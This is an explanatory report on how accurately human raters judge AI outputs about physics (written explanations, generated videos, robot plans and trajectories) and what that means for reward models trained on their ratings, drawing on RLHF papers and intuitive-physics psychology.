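# How reliable human ratings of AI physical reasoning are as a training signal

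## What is rated and how a rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) describes three core stages. First, human raters give feedback. Next, a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The AI system, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The policy can be a language model, a video generator or a robot controller.

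RLHF became familiar through chatbots, where raters often judge tone or helpfulness and reasonable people can differ. Physical outputs leave less room for disagreement, because a dropped ball takes a definite time to reach the floor and a gripper either holds the cup or does not. In this report, ground truth means what is physically the case, as established by derivation, measurement, simulation or execution rather than opinion. Whether a policy learns correct physics from its raters depends on how closely their judgements match the ground truth.

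### Four kinds of output

Suppose someone asks a language model how long a steel ball takes to fall 20 metres in a vacuum. The model answers "about two seconds" and adds that a lighter ball would take longer. Both parts of this written physics explanation can be checked by derivation. The time is √(2h/g) = √(40/9.8), or 2.02 seconds, and mass does not appear in the formula, so the remark about the lighter ball is wrong. Automatic checks tend to cover only the number. *Physics Reasoner* (2024), a method for solving textbook problems, compares the final answer with the correct one and allows a 5% tolerance, so the model's answer would pass. Simulation can supply more correct answers to check against. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes training language models on scenes run in a physics engine, with the forces and motions recorded. It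 also says that simulators lack native support for many phenomena and that adding them takes human engineering. The explanation itself is therefore still judged largely by people. Kapuriya (2024), in *MM-PhyRLHF*, used a ranking-based form of human feedback for this purpose, with a model that answers illustrated physics questions from Indian high schools.

Generated video is harder to check. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave video generators the opening frame of a robot scene and an instruction, and catalogued the physical violations in the results. In one violation, an object rises although the gripper has closed on nothing. A developer could film or simulate the same scene and compare the two videos, but the same frame and instruction allow many valid continuations, so a difference from the reference video does not prove a violation. A close visual match can also still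 contain an impossible contact. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) lists other automatic signals, including verifiable physical proxies, geometric consistency and learned physics reward models. A learned reward model needs labels, however, and in *WorldPhy* they came from people.

A written robot plan is a list of steps for a robot to carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, a system in which a language model estimates how useful each of a kitchen robot's skills would be next, and a second model estimates the chance that the skill succeeds from the current state. The system picks the skill with the highest product of the two estimates, then repeats. When a user said they had spilled something, its plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop. The ground truth for a plan is the result of executing it on a real robot or in a simulator.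 *From Language to Action* (2026) takes the simulator's final world state as the true outcome and reports that the language model's own assessment of success could differ from it.

Executability and correctness are also separate properties of a plan, and a plan can have one without the other. A plan is executable if an environment can parse and carry out every step, and correct if the steps accomplish the task. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program that sends a robot wandering around the house is highly executable but mostly useless, while instructions in a person's own words are probably correct but may omit opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Software can test executability. The team considered a gold-standard measurement of correctness impractical for open-ended household tasks, and it hired raters on Mechanical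 Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Comparison with a reference plan was a poor substitute because different people's programs for the same task never scored above 0.489 against each other on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. *ALRM* (2026) explains that correct plans can differ because some tasks, such as moving all the objects into a basket, can be done in any order.

The last kind of output is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions of a robot or a simulated body. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid steadying a cup carrier with one hand while it inserted a bottle with the other. Because the run has already happened, one can observe whether the bottle ended up in the carrier. But task completion doesn't measure smoothness, contact quality or safety, all of which affect whether a human operator would accept the run. One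 can try to write these criteria into a formula, but *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) describes such handcrafted objectives as brittle, and the usual alternative on real robots, human labelling, as labour-intensive.

*PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a more graded check for computer-generated human motion. It uses a simulator to find a motion that obeys physical law and stays as close as possible to the original, then takes the size of the correction as the error. This required refining every motion in the dataset with reinforcement learning. One example motion looks realistic but ends in a fall when simulated, while another looks odd but runs without trouble. The first has physical plausibility, which is the degree to which an event looks possible to a person. The second has physical feasibility, which means that it can happen under physical law with the given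 body.

### Forms of rating

Raters answer yes or no, score an output on a scale, or choose between two outputs. In WorldPhy, four raters with experience in robotics answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of roughly 2,000 videos. Six questions concerned physics, such as whether solid objects pass through each other and whether the contact explains the movement, and one concerned the instruction. More than 12,000 ratings remained after filtering. SayCan put each yes-or-no question to three raters and used the answer that at least two of them gave.

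A rating scale records degree, but some scales combine several qualities in one score. Raters in *SPAR* (2026) gave one score from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility and another for whether the requested event took place. The scorer for visual plausibility in *WBench* (2026) instead assigns one of five grades, from "Perfect" to "Bad", to a video's overall appearance and motion together, so a "Poor" might reflect bad rendering or bad physics.

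With a preference pair, the rater marks one of two outputs as better. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes an interface where raters compare two videos side by side, judging physics, visual quality and fit to the prompt separately. In *RoboArena* (2025), a distributed network of raters made more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven policies on real robots, which the organisers used to rank the policies.

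Which form of rating is best is unsettled. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) objects to pairs because two videos of similar quality force an arbitrary choice, and to scales because the boundary between a 3 and a 4 is unclear. Its raters instead passed or failed one video at a time against written criteria. The criteria for physical plausibility covered motion and inertia, interactions such as falls, collisions and splashes, and the behaviour of materials like water, smoke and cloth. Five raters who tried both methods reached 77% raw agreement on single videos and 55% on pairs, though raw agreement also depends on how many answers a task allows. Pass-or-fail ratings lose detail, since a slightly wrong video and an absurd one both fail.

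Pass/fail labels can also be converted into preference pairs. Lian and colleagues built 350,000 pairs by treating every passing video as preferable to every failing one, even when the two came from different prompts. They added 150,000 ties between passing videos but none between failing videos, because two failures may differ in severity.

### From rating to reward model to policy

Training begins with a batch of outputs and the ratings that people give them. The developers then fit the reward model, usually a neural network that takes in an output and returns a single number, r. For preference pairs the standard link between that number and a rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry formula:

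P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to human preferences between two trajectory segments, an approach it traces to Christiano and colleagues (2017).

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to one recording of a robot inserting a bottle and 0.5 to another. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a rater prefers the first recording. Equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5. Each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty here is 0.20 if the rater chose the first recording and 1.70 if the rater chose the second. An optimiser adjusts the network to lower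 the total penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of whatever raters tend to choose. A tie counts as half a choice for each side and pulls the two scores together. The formula doesn't include whether the rater was right, so a mistaken choice is counted the same way as a correct one.

Some designs collect more than the rater's choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters also record their reasons for preferring a clip, and the reward model learns to predict both the preference and the reasons.

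Next, the reward model scores the videos, without a person looking at each one. Lian and colleagues had a video generator produce videos in groups of eight and scored each video with their reward model. They subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then made the generator more likely to produce the videos with positive results and less likely to produce those with negative results.

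Chen and colleagues had people compare only 100 pairs of robot runs. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, proposed several sequences of step-by-step scores for each run, and the team kept the sequences whose totals best matched the human choices. They trained a reward model on these sequences and used it to score new runs, 100 per task in each of two cycles. They labelled a segment of a run good if it scored in the top 30% among segments that began from a similar view, and bad otherwise, then retrained the policy with these labels attached. The reward model stayed fixed, so any misjudgement it learned from the 100 comparisons would have affected both cycles.

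Some projects use human ratings directly as the reward, without a reward model. When SayCan's developers trained individual skills, raters watched video of the robot's attempt, and the attempt received a reward of 1 if two of three raters called it a success and 0 otherwise.

### Accuracy, agreement and preference

People often confuse three questions about ratings: whether the rater is right, whether raters agree, and whether they like the output. For example, five raters might watch a generated video of a vase falling from a shelf in soft evening light. All five call the fall realistic and prefer the clip to a plainer one in which the vase falls correctly, but frame-by-frame timing shows that the first fall took twice as long as it should under gravity. The raters agreed and had a clear preference, but they were wrong about the physics.

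Accuracy measures agreement with ground truth. Inter-rater agreement measures how closely raters match each other, often with a correction for chance. Preference requires no standard outside the rater. Published work can blur these terms. For example, Lian and colleagues report 80% accuracy for their reward model on physical plausibility and bodily deformity, in videos from generators outside its training set. Human raters supplied the labels in that test, so the figure measures how well the model predicts human ratings.

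Alsagheer and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy separately. Ten participants judged GPT-4's answers to questions about rational reasoning, and the researchers recorded how often each person repeated the same verdict in a second round and how often the verdicts differed from an expert's labels. Participants who had scored well on a rationality test repeated 92% of their verdicts and disagreed with the expert on 8%, while the others repeated 45% and disagreed on 34%. The sample is tiny, a single doctoral student wrote the expert labels, and none of the questions concerned physics. The more consistent group was also more accurate here, but a rater who holds a firm misconception about falling objects will repeat the same wrong verdict every time.

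### Kinds of error

Such a misconception matters more when many people hold it, because errors that most raters share don't average out the way random errors do. If each rater independently misjudges one output in five, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But if a video fools four people in five, a majority of three will accept it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%, so paying for more ratings makes the result slightly worse.

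The direction of a mistake matters as well. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters call right, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that they call wrong. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a video model for predicting robot behaviour, offers a worked case, with GPT-5 in the rater's place and human labels standing in for the truth. On 100 real robot clips, half of them successes, GPT-5 matched the human label 78 times. It accepted 5 of the 50 failures and rejected 17 of the 50 successes, which gives a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 34%. The single figure of 78% conceals that imbalance. (A preference pair involves no acceptance or rejection. The corresponding mistake there is to mark the physically worse output as better.)

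The harm done by a given error rate depends on how often the policy succeeds. Early in training, a robot might succeed in one run out of ten. With the same two error rates, a judge rating 100 such runs would accept about 7 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so more than half of the runs used as successes in training would be failures.

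## How people judge physical events

Psychologists were measuring how people judge falling, thrown and colliding objects long before anyone trained an AI system on such judgements. They call people's untaught expectations about motion intuitive physics. The experimenter in these studies knows the correct answers. But none of the experiments in this section used AI outputs, so any conclusions about raters are inferred from ordinary viewers who looked at drawings, balls and animated figures.

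### Predicting a path from a drawing

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path that a moving object would follow in several situations. In one problem, the student looks down on a curved tube lying flat and imagines a ball shot through it. Once the ball leaves the tube, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels straight in the direction it was moving at the opening. Many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, showed striking misconceptions about motion. Later researchers repeated the tube problem and its variants, and *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* puts the average share of curved answers at around 36%, or 49% among people with no formal physics education.

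Majority voting would do little against a misconception this common. If 36% of raters accept a curved path, a majority of five will still accept it about 25% of the time. (Drawing a wrong path and accepting someone else's are different tasks, so this figure is only a guide.)

People also misjudge how objects fall from a moving carrier. *Intuitive Physics* (McCloskey, 1983) reports that when students were asked about a ball dropped by a walking person, only 45% knew that it moves forward as it falls, while 49% thought it would fall straight down and 6% thought it would move backward. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed. If it is dropped from a height of 1 metre at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it falls for √(2/9.8), or 0.45 seconds, and lands about 0.7 metres ahead of the point of release. Expecting a straight fall is understandable, since the ball does fall straight down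 relative to the walker.

McCloskey compared such answers to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a push gives an object an internal force that keeps it moving until the force runs out. But people don't apply that theory consistently. When researchers describe the curved tube as a garden hose with water coming out, people correctly predict a straight path. They seem to answer from whatever experience the question brings to mind, so the wording of a rating question could change the error rate even when the physics stays the same.

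### Judging mass from a collision

People can also watch one object strike another and say which is heavier. The motion contains enough information to answer, because the total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same in a collision. The lighter object must therefore undergo the larger change in velocity:

m_A / m_B = (change in B's velocity) / (change in A's velocity)

Gilden and Proffitt (1994) argue in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions* that viewers use two separate heuristics to judge which of two colliding objects is lighter. One is that the object that bounces back is lighter, and the other is that the object that leaves the collision faster is lighter.

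One can work out where these rules fail. Suppose object A moves at speed u and hits a stationary object B head-on. Let e be the coefficient of restitution, which is the speed at which the objects separate divided by the speed at which they approached. It is 1 for a perfectly elastic collision and 0 for objects that stick together. The velocities afterwards are:

v_A = u(m_A − e·m_B) / (m_A + m_B)

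v_B = u(1 + e)·m_A / (m_A + m_B)

A bounces back only if e·m_B is greater than m_A, which requires B to be heavier, so the bounce rule gives no wrong answers here. The speed rule is worse, because whenever A doesn't bounce back and the objects separate, B leaves faster than A and is judged lighter whatever the masses are. If a 1 kg object A hits a 1.5 kg object B with e = 0.5, A then moves at 0.1u and B at 0.6u, so B is judged lighter under the speed rule although it is 50% heavier. The changes in velocity, 0.9u for A and 0.6u for B, give the correct mass ratio. A rater who relied on the speed rule might reject a correct video of this collision if the prompt described B as the heavier object.

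Runeson (1995) disputed Gilden and Proffitt's analysis in *Support for the cue-heuristic model is based on suboptimal observer performance*, arguing that the two experiments behind it varied too little and confounded factors that a proper test would separate. He analysed a third experiment and found conditions in which observers used only the velocities along the line of impact. If he is right, some viewers may pick up something closer to the correct ratio, at least when they perform well.

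### Mental simulation

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed a more general mechanism, an "intuitive physics engine" similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. In their account, a person looking at a stack of dishes makes a rough estimate of where each dish is, imagines the scene moving forward a few times from slightly different starting positions, and judges that the stack will topple if it topples in most of those runs. One such model fitted data from five tasks and reproduced several known illusions and biases.

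*Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (Hamrick et al., 2016) describes these simulations as approximate, because they estimate the consequences of Newton's equations step by step rather than solving them exactly, and probabilistic, because vision is noisy and people don't know everything about a scene. People can use the same simulations to infer hidden properties such as mass. If a forklift carrying a container is about to tip over, a person can conclude that the container is heavy, since the forklift would probably stay upright with a light one.

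Noise of this kind predictably leads viewers to judge some stable stacks as unstable. Consider a stable stack with five joints, where the weight above each joint is centred a tenth of a block's width inside the supporting edge. If, for illustration, a viewer's estimate of each position has a standard deviation of two tenths of a width, each joint will seem to overhang too far about 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five seems to is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The viewer would expect the stack to fall in most imagined runs and might reject a correct video in which it stands.

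*Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects* (Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, 2013) models how people judge mass from collisions. In this model, often called "noisy Newton", the viewer knows the correct laws but sees the velocities imprecisely, and so combines what they see with what they expected. This pulls their estimates towards the expectation, and the model makes the same mass errors as people even though it uses the correct laws.

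A later experiment tested the two explanations against each other by making one of the objects invisible after the collision. The leading heuristic model relies on comparing the objects' exit speeds, so it predicts that people will guess when they can see only one. Newton's laws still allow an inference. For example, if B leaves faster than A arrived, B must be lighter. Participants did better than chance, and their answers followed the pattern the noisy Newton model predicted.

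The strongest evidence against simulation is that people can rate two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. If someone imagines a scene ten times and a ball hits a block in six of the runs, the ball can't hit the block and knock it over in more than six. Anyone who judges both events by counting the same runs should therefore never rate the combination as more likely than the hit alone. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed participants videos of physical scenes and asked them to estimate the probability of either a single event or two events together. In the first experiment, the 60 participants consistently rated the combination as more likely. Two further experiments addressed alternative explanations and extended the result to other scenes.

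Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Partial Mental Simulation Explains Fallacies in Physical Reasoning* that people save effort by simulating only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. A question that mentions a second object can lead viewers to add that object to the simulation and see a way the outcome could happen that they had left out before. Their model of this process closely fitted people's answers on an extended set of similar scenes. This account keeps the idea that people simulate physical events, but it implies that raters may miss errors in the parts of a scene they don't simulate. For example, a rater who is asked whether a gripper lifted a cup may never consider whether the plate next to it moved correctly.

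The disagreement also affects how to reduce rating errors. If the errors come from noisy vision, sharper or slower video should help, but a rater who follows a misleading rule of thumb would make the same mistake however clear the video was. The collision evidence favours noisy simulation over the original heuristics, but the probability errors show that people don't simply run an accurate physics engine. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

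### Where watching helps and where it doesn't

People judge many events better when they see them happen. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) showed people the curved-tube problem either as static pictures or as a moving event and asked them to select the natural path. Adults did better when they saw the motion.

Adults also judge falling objects more accurately when they can see the motion. *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* reviews research in which adults found a free fall natural only if the object sped up, and a drop from a moving carrier natural only if the object followed a parabola. Yet many adults make mistakes about the same paths and accelerations when they can't see the motion. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) considered this somewhat paradoxical, since people who can perceive mechanical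 forces around them ought to understand the outcome of simple events.

One explanation, from Proffitt and Gilden (1989), is that people judge motion well only when a single kind of information is enough. Once a ball has left a tube, a viewer can treat it as a moving point and look only at its path. In a drawing, the tube's shape still suggests a curve. The explanation also implies that watching should help less when an object's shape and rotation matter. For example, when a spinning block hits the floor on one corner, the viewer must combine the block's movement through space with its spin.

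Physical action can improve performance too. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people predicted curved paths, as in earlier studies, but were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out of a tube. The paper attributes this to perception and action using different processes in the brain. Raters of video or text can't use that ability directly because they have no ball to catch.

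Thrown balls are an important exception to the benefit of watching motion. A ball receives no further push after it leaves the hand, and gravity slows it as it rises. But in paper-and-pencil tests, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of participants believed the ball would continue to accelerate. People showed the same mistaken belief when they watched computer animations in which the ball left the hand at a shallow angle. Viewers also accepted unnatural path shapes, though they tended to tolerate them less as the ball got further from the thrower. This tolerance is hard to reconcile with people's insistence on a parabola for a dropped object. Perhaps the difference between a vertical drop and a parabola is far more obvious than the difference between two arcs.

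### Thresholds for noticing wrong motion

Researchers in computer animation wanted to know how large a physical error could be before viewers objected, because a cruder simulation takes less computing time. *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) measured this for collisions. Fourteen or fifteen observers took part in each block of experiments. In most experiments, they saw a grey ball hit a stationary one. They pressed one mouse button if the motion looked natural and the other if it looked distorted.

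The team used a staircase procedure. The computer increased the error after each "natural" answer and reduced it after each "distorted" answer, until the observer had switched answers eight times. The team averaged the error at the last four switches to get the threshold, the size of error that the observer accepts half the time. The computer alternated randomly among several staircases so that observers couldn't anticipate the next trial.

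*Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009) uses the results to set numerical limits on error in simple scenes. Within these limits, a ball can leave the collision up to 40% too slowly or 50% too fast, and its direction can be off by about 50 degrees one way or 60 degrees the other. A ball moving 50% too fast has 2.25 times the correct kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

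O'Sullivan's observers were more willing to accept collisions in which both balls' speeds were increased by the same proportion than ones in which they were decreased, although the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance. This is physically odd. Both changes violate conservation of momentum, but only the increase also creates energy, whereas real collisions often lose energy to heat and sound.

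To estimate how often viewers would accept other sizes of error, O'Sullivan and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to each threshold. If T is the threshold and x is the size of the error, their formula simplifies to:

P(accepted) = 2^(−(x/T)²)

People accept an error half the size of the threshold 84% of the time, and an error twice the size of the threshold 6% of the time. The experiments measured the threshold, T, which is the error size people accept 50% of the time. The other two percentages are less reliable because they depend on an assumed curve shape.

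Observers tolerated much larger errors in the direction of the moving ball than in the direction of the ball it struck. The team's working assumption was that observers were watching the struck ball. A gap between the balls at the moment of impact was far easier to miss when the camera angle hid it. On average, observers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between contact and movement, nearly two frames of video at 30 frames per second. In a separate experiment with objects that began to spin after being hit, observers found errors in spin rate harder to detect than errors in speed along a path. They complained about that task more than any other, which fits Proffitt and Gilden's view that rotating objects overload people's judgement.

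The type of display can change the result considerably. Kaiser and Proffitt (1987), in *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, used a similar method with flat discs and concluded that observers were competent at telling natural collisions from anomalous ones. O'Sullivan's observers, who saw larger, three-dimensional balls, tolerated almost twice as much error in direction. The team suggested that the third dimension added uncertainty. If so, people may judge collisions in realistic video less accurately than their results with simple diagrams suggest.

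Human movement produces a different pattern. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recordings of people jumping. While a jumper is in the air, gravity changes the vertical speed, but the horizontal speed should stay almost constant because there is little air resistance. Viewers detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. In a follow-up, *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors when the character looked more human. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may have contributed.

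No single rule about speed accounts for all of the results on moving bodies and objects. The evidence from throwing rules out the idea that people forgive extra speed in objects but not in bodies. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, viewers who saw a virtual person throw a ball were less tolerant of a release that was too slow than of one that was too fast. When a ramp replaced the person, the pattern reversed. This may be because a person could throw harder than their movement suggests, while a ramp can't add effort. But colliding balls can't add effort either, and O'Sullivan's observers preferred them too fast.

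People can still notice large gains in energy. In *The psychophysics of bouncing*, participants classified moving objects as physically bouncing, animated or something else. A coefficient of restitution above 1, meaning that the object rebounds faster than it arrived, was a crucial cue that the object was alive. A rater who notices the extra energy may therefore decide that the object is moving by itself and fail to mark a violation of physics.

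People can miss a small violation of a principle they hold firmly. *Early knowledge of object motion* describes two such principles, continuity (an object's path has no gaps) and solidity (two objects can't occupy the same place at the same time). There is evidence that continuity is part of adults' core knowledge. Yet in *Perception of Collisions between Virtual Characters*, viewers judged contact least accurately in a range that included overlaps of up to 3 centimetres between two human figures.

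Attention has a similar effect on whether viewers notice a limb changing length. *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion* (Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne, 2004) found that viewers could detect a 3% change when they concentrated on the limb, but could miss changes of more than 20% when their attention was elsewhere.

Predicting what viewers will notice is even harder in crowded scenes. Yeh and colleagues simulated a building with brick walls, ten human figures, flying cannonballs and two crashing cars. They then changed only the order in which the software solved its equations, so neither version was more correct than the other. Some velocities differed in direction by up to 99 degrees, well beyond the limits from the two-ball experiments, but the team found the differences imperceptible or brief. They judged this themselves, without a panel of viewers. Still, the two-ball limits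 are too strict for busy scenes, and they come from people who had been told to look for distortions. A rater who is also judging image quality and fit to the prompt would probably miss more.

### Violations that people notice and miss

The responses below apply to the displays used in each study and could change with a different viewpoint or a busier scene.

| Violation | Typical response | Study |
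|---|---|---|
| An object falls without speeding up | Noticed | *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* |
| A ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube | Noticed more often in motion than in static pictures | Kaiser and colleagues |
| A jumper's horizontal speed changes in mid-air | Noticed more easily than a vertical error | Reitsma and Pollard |
| An object rebounds faster than it arrived | Noticed, but may make the object seem alive | *The psychophysics of bouncing* |
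| A thrown ball keeps accelerating after a shallow release | Often missed | Hecht and Bertamini |
| A struck ball starts to move 60 milliseconds late | Missed about half the time | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| A ball moves before contact, with the gap hidden by the camera angle | Missed far more often than a visible gap | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| Two human figures overlap by up to 3 centimetres | Often misjudged | *Perception of Collisions between Virtual Characters* |

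## Ratings of written physics explanations

Raters of a written explanation have to follow its argument and compare it with what they already know, or work out the answer independently, because there is no motion to watch. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from physics students, who know more physics than the general public but usually have no training as raters.

### Accepting wrong answers

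Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave 27 students with a background in physics 30 minutes and access to ChatGPT 3.5 to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad. The team had first checked that ChatGPT couldn't solve the problems directly. Rating the replies was optional, and the students rated 165 of 272. They marked 47% of these good, 29% neutral and 24% bad, while two physicists judged about 22% of the replies correct. The students averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and a comparison group of 12 students who used a search engine averaged 1.83.

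ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the 22% is only of historical interest. The students' mistakes are still of interest, but the paper's main figure for them, a "false-positive rate" of 57%, is hard to interpret. The term normally means the share of wrong replies that were accepted. The paper instead explains it as more than half of all replies being wrong but accepted, which can't be correct because students accepted only 47% of the replies they rated.

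The paper also reports that students accepted 91% of the right replies. If 22 of every 100 rated replies were right, students accepted about 20 of those. They accepted 47 replies in total, so about 27 of the accepted replies were wrong. That is 57% of the accepted replies but 35% of the 78 wrong replies. The 57% may therefore be the share of acceptances that were mistaken.

The figure could also be an actual false acceptance rate if the researchers left out the neutral ratings. If all 29 neutral ratings went to wrong replies, students gave a clear verdict on 49 wrong replies and accepted 27 of them, or 55%. If three of the neutral ratings went to right replies instead, the rate is 57%. So the students accepted between a third and three fifths of the wrong replies, depending on how one treats neutral ratings.

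Stronger students can miss errors too. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, used GPT-4o to comment on solutions written by entrants to the German Physics Olympiad. They gave the model the main steps of an expert solution to each problem, but its feedback still contained errors in 13 of 64 cases. Only two students mentioned an error in their written remarks. Not everyone left remarks, so some students may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the ratings also suggest that students missed errors. On the problem that most students attempted, correct feedback averaged 4.3 out of 5 for apparent correctness and faulty feedback averaged 4.0. With 36 ratings, nine of them for faulty feedback, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

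One student who did object rated the feedback 1 out of 5. The model had marked the student's correct solution wrong because it used an unusual choice of axes. This student had already solved the problem and so could check the feedback against that solution.

### What the rater already knows

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, tested the effect of prior knowledge more directly. They showed about 100 university physics students three mechanics questions with four answers each and told them that ChatGPT had written all the answers. The researchers had actually written one answer to each question as a correct sample solution. The other three came from ChatGPT and were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would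 have earned on the question in an exam.

The easiest question asked whether a solid or a hollow cylinder of the same mass and outer radius reaches the bottom of a slope first. A cylinder with mass M, radius R and moment of inertia I that rolls without slipping accelerates at:

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/(MR²))

The moment of inertia is ½MR² for a solid cylinder and close to MR² for a thin-walled hollow one. Because its moment of inertia is smaller, the solid cylinder accelerates faster down the incline, at two thirds of g sin θ compared with about half for the hollow one. One ChatGPT answer named the right cylinder but claimed that its moment of inertia was larger, an error that a rater who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

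Most of the students had seen this question in an exercise a few weeks earlier, and they rated the sample solution well above the ChatGPT answers, with 4.03 out of 5 for scientific accuracy compared with an average of about 2.1. The gap was larger among students who expected to score well on the question. The same pattern appeared less clearly on a question about waves.

The difference in ratings between ChatGPT's answer and the sample solution nearly disappeared on the hardest question, which asked why paper scraps in a glass of stirred water gather in the middle of the bottom. Friction with the glass slows the lowest layer of water, so the pressure created by the faster rotation above pushes that layer inwards, and it carries the scraps along. One ChatGPT answer attributed the result to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents", which doesn't explain why the scraps end up in the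 middle. Students rated it close to the sample solution. The paper's abstract describes the two as equally rated, but its statistical test found that students rated the sample solution higher for accuracy (p = 0.01).

These results fit the idea that people need to know the topic to see what is missing from an answer. The evidence is indirect, because students' guesses about their exam marks are a rough measure of knowledge.

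Partial knowledge can also lead raters to reject solutions for the wrong reasons. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), 15 groups of introductory physics students solved a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. They then judged a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem, about a small sphere rolling inside a rotating bowl. The model had skipped a numerical integration and given only a qualitative description where the problem needed a calculated curve. Many groups gave the solution high scores, largely because it looked polished and organised. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their own physics misconceptions.

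Counting right and wrong verdicts would credit those sceptical groups with spotting a flawed solution, even though they hadn't found the flaw. The same misconceptions could have led them to reject a correct solution.

### Wording, length and technical detail

Raters who can't check the physics may fall back on how well an answer reads. In Dahlkemper's study, students who rated an answer's language highly also tended to rate its science highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. After the researchers adjusted the accuracy ratings for the language ratings, the share of variation in accuracy ratings explained by which answer students read fell from 49% to 26% on the wave question. It fell less on the other two questions, from 53% to 46% and from 57% to 43%.

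Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude that good writing makes an answer seem more accurate. But students may also find an answer clearer because they believe it.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) told language models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. The paid raters marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 for each type of error. Raters reported fewer factual errors, and fewer cases where an output misrepresented the request, than these checks found. The shortfall was about 5 to 8 percentage points for hesitant outputs and about 17 to 22 for assertive ones.

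The outputs in this experiment were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so applying the result to physics is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for raters who can't follow a derivation, since they have little except the tone to judge by. A physicist who checks each line should be less affected.

The experiment also gives some support to the reverse explanation of Dahlkemper's correlations. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they were instructed to judge facts independently of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

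Longer explanations can also make users more confident in a model's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found this effect in experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that 322 people who judged explanations of psychological findings were more satisfied with longer explanations and, separately, with ones that contained irrelevant neuroscience. A physics rater can't correct for this simply by preferring short answers, because a short derivation may leave out a necessary step, as o4-mini's did.

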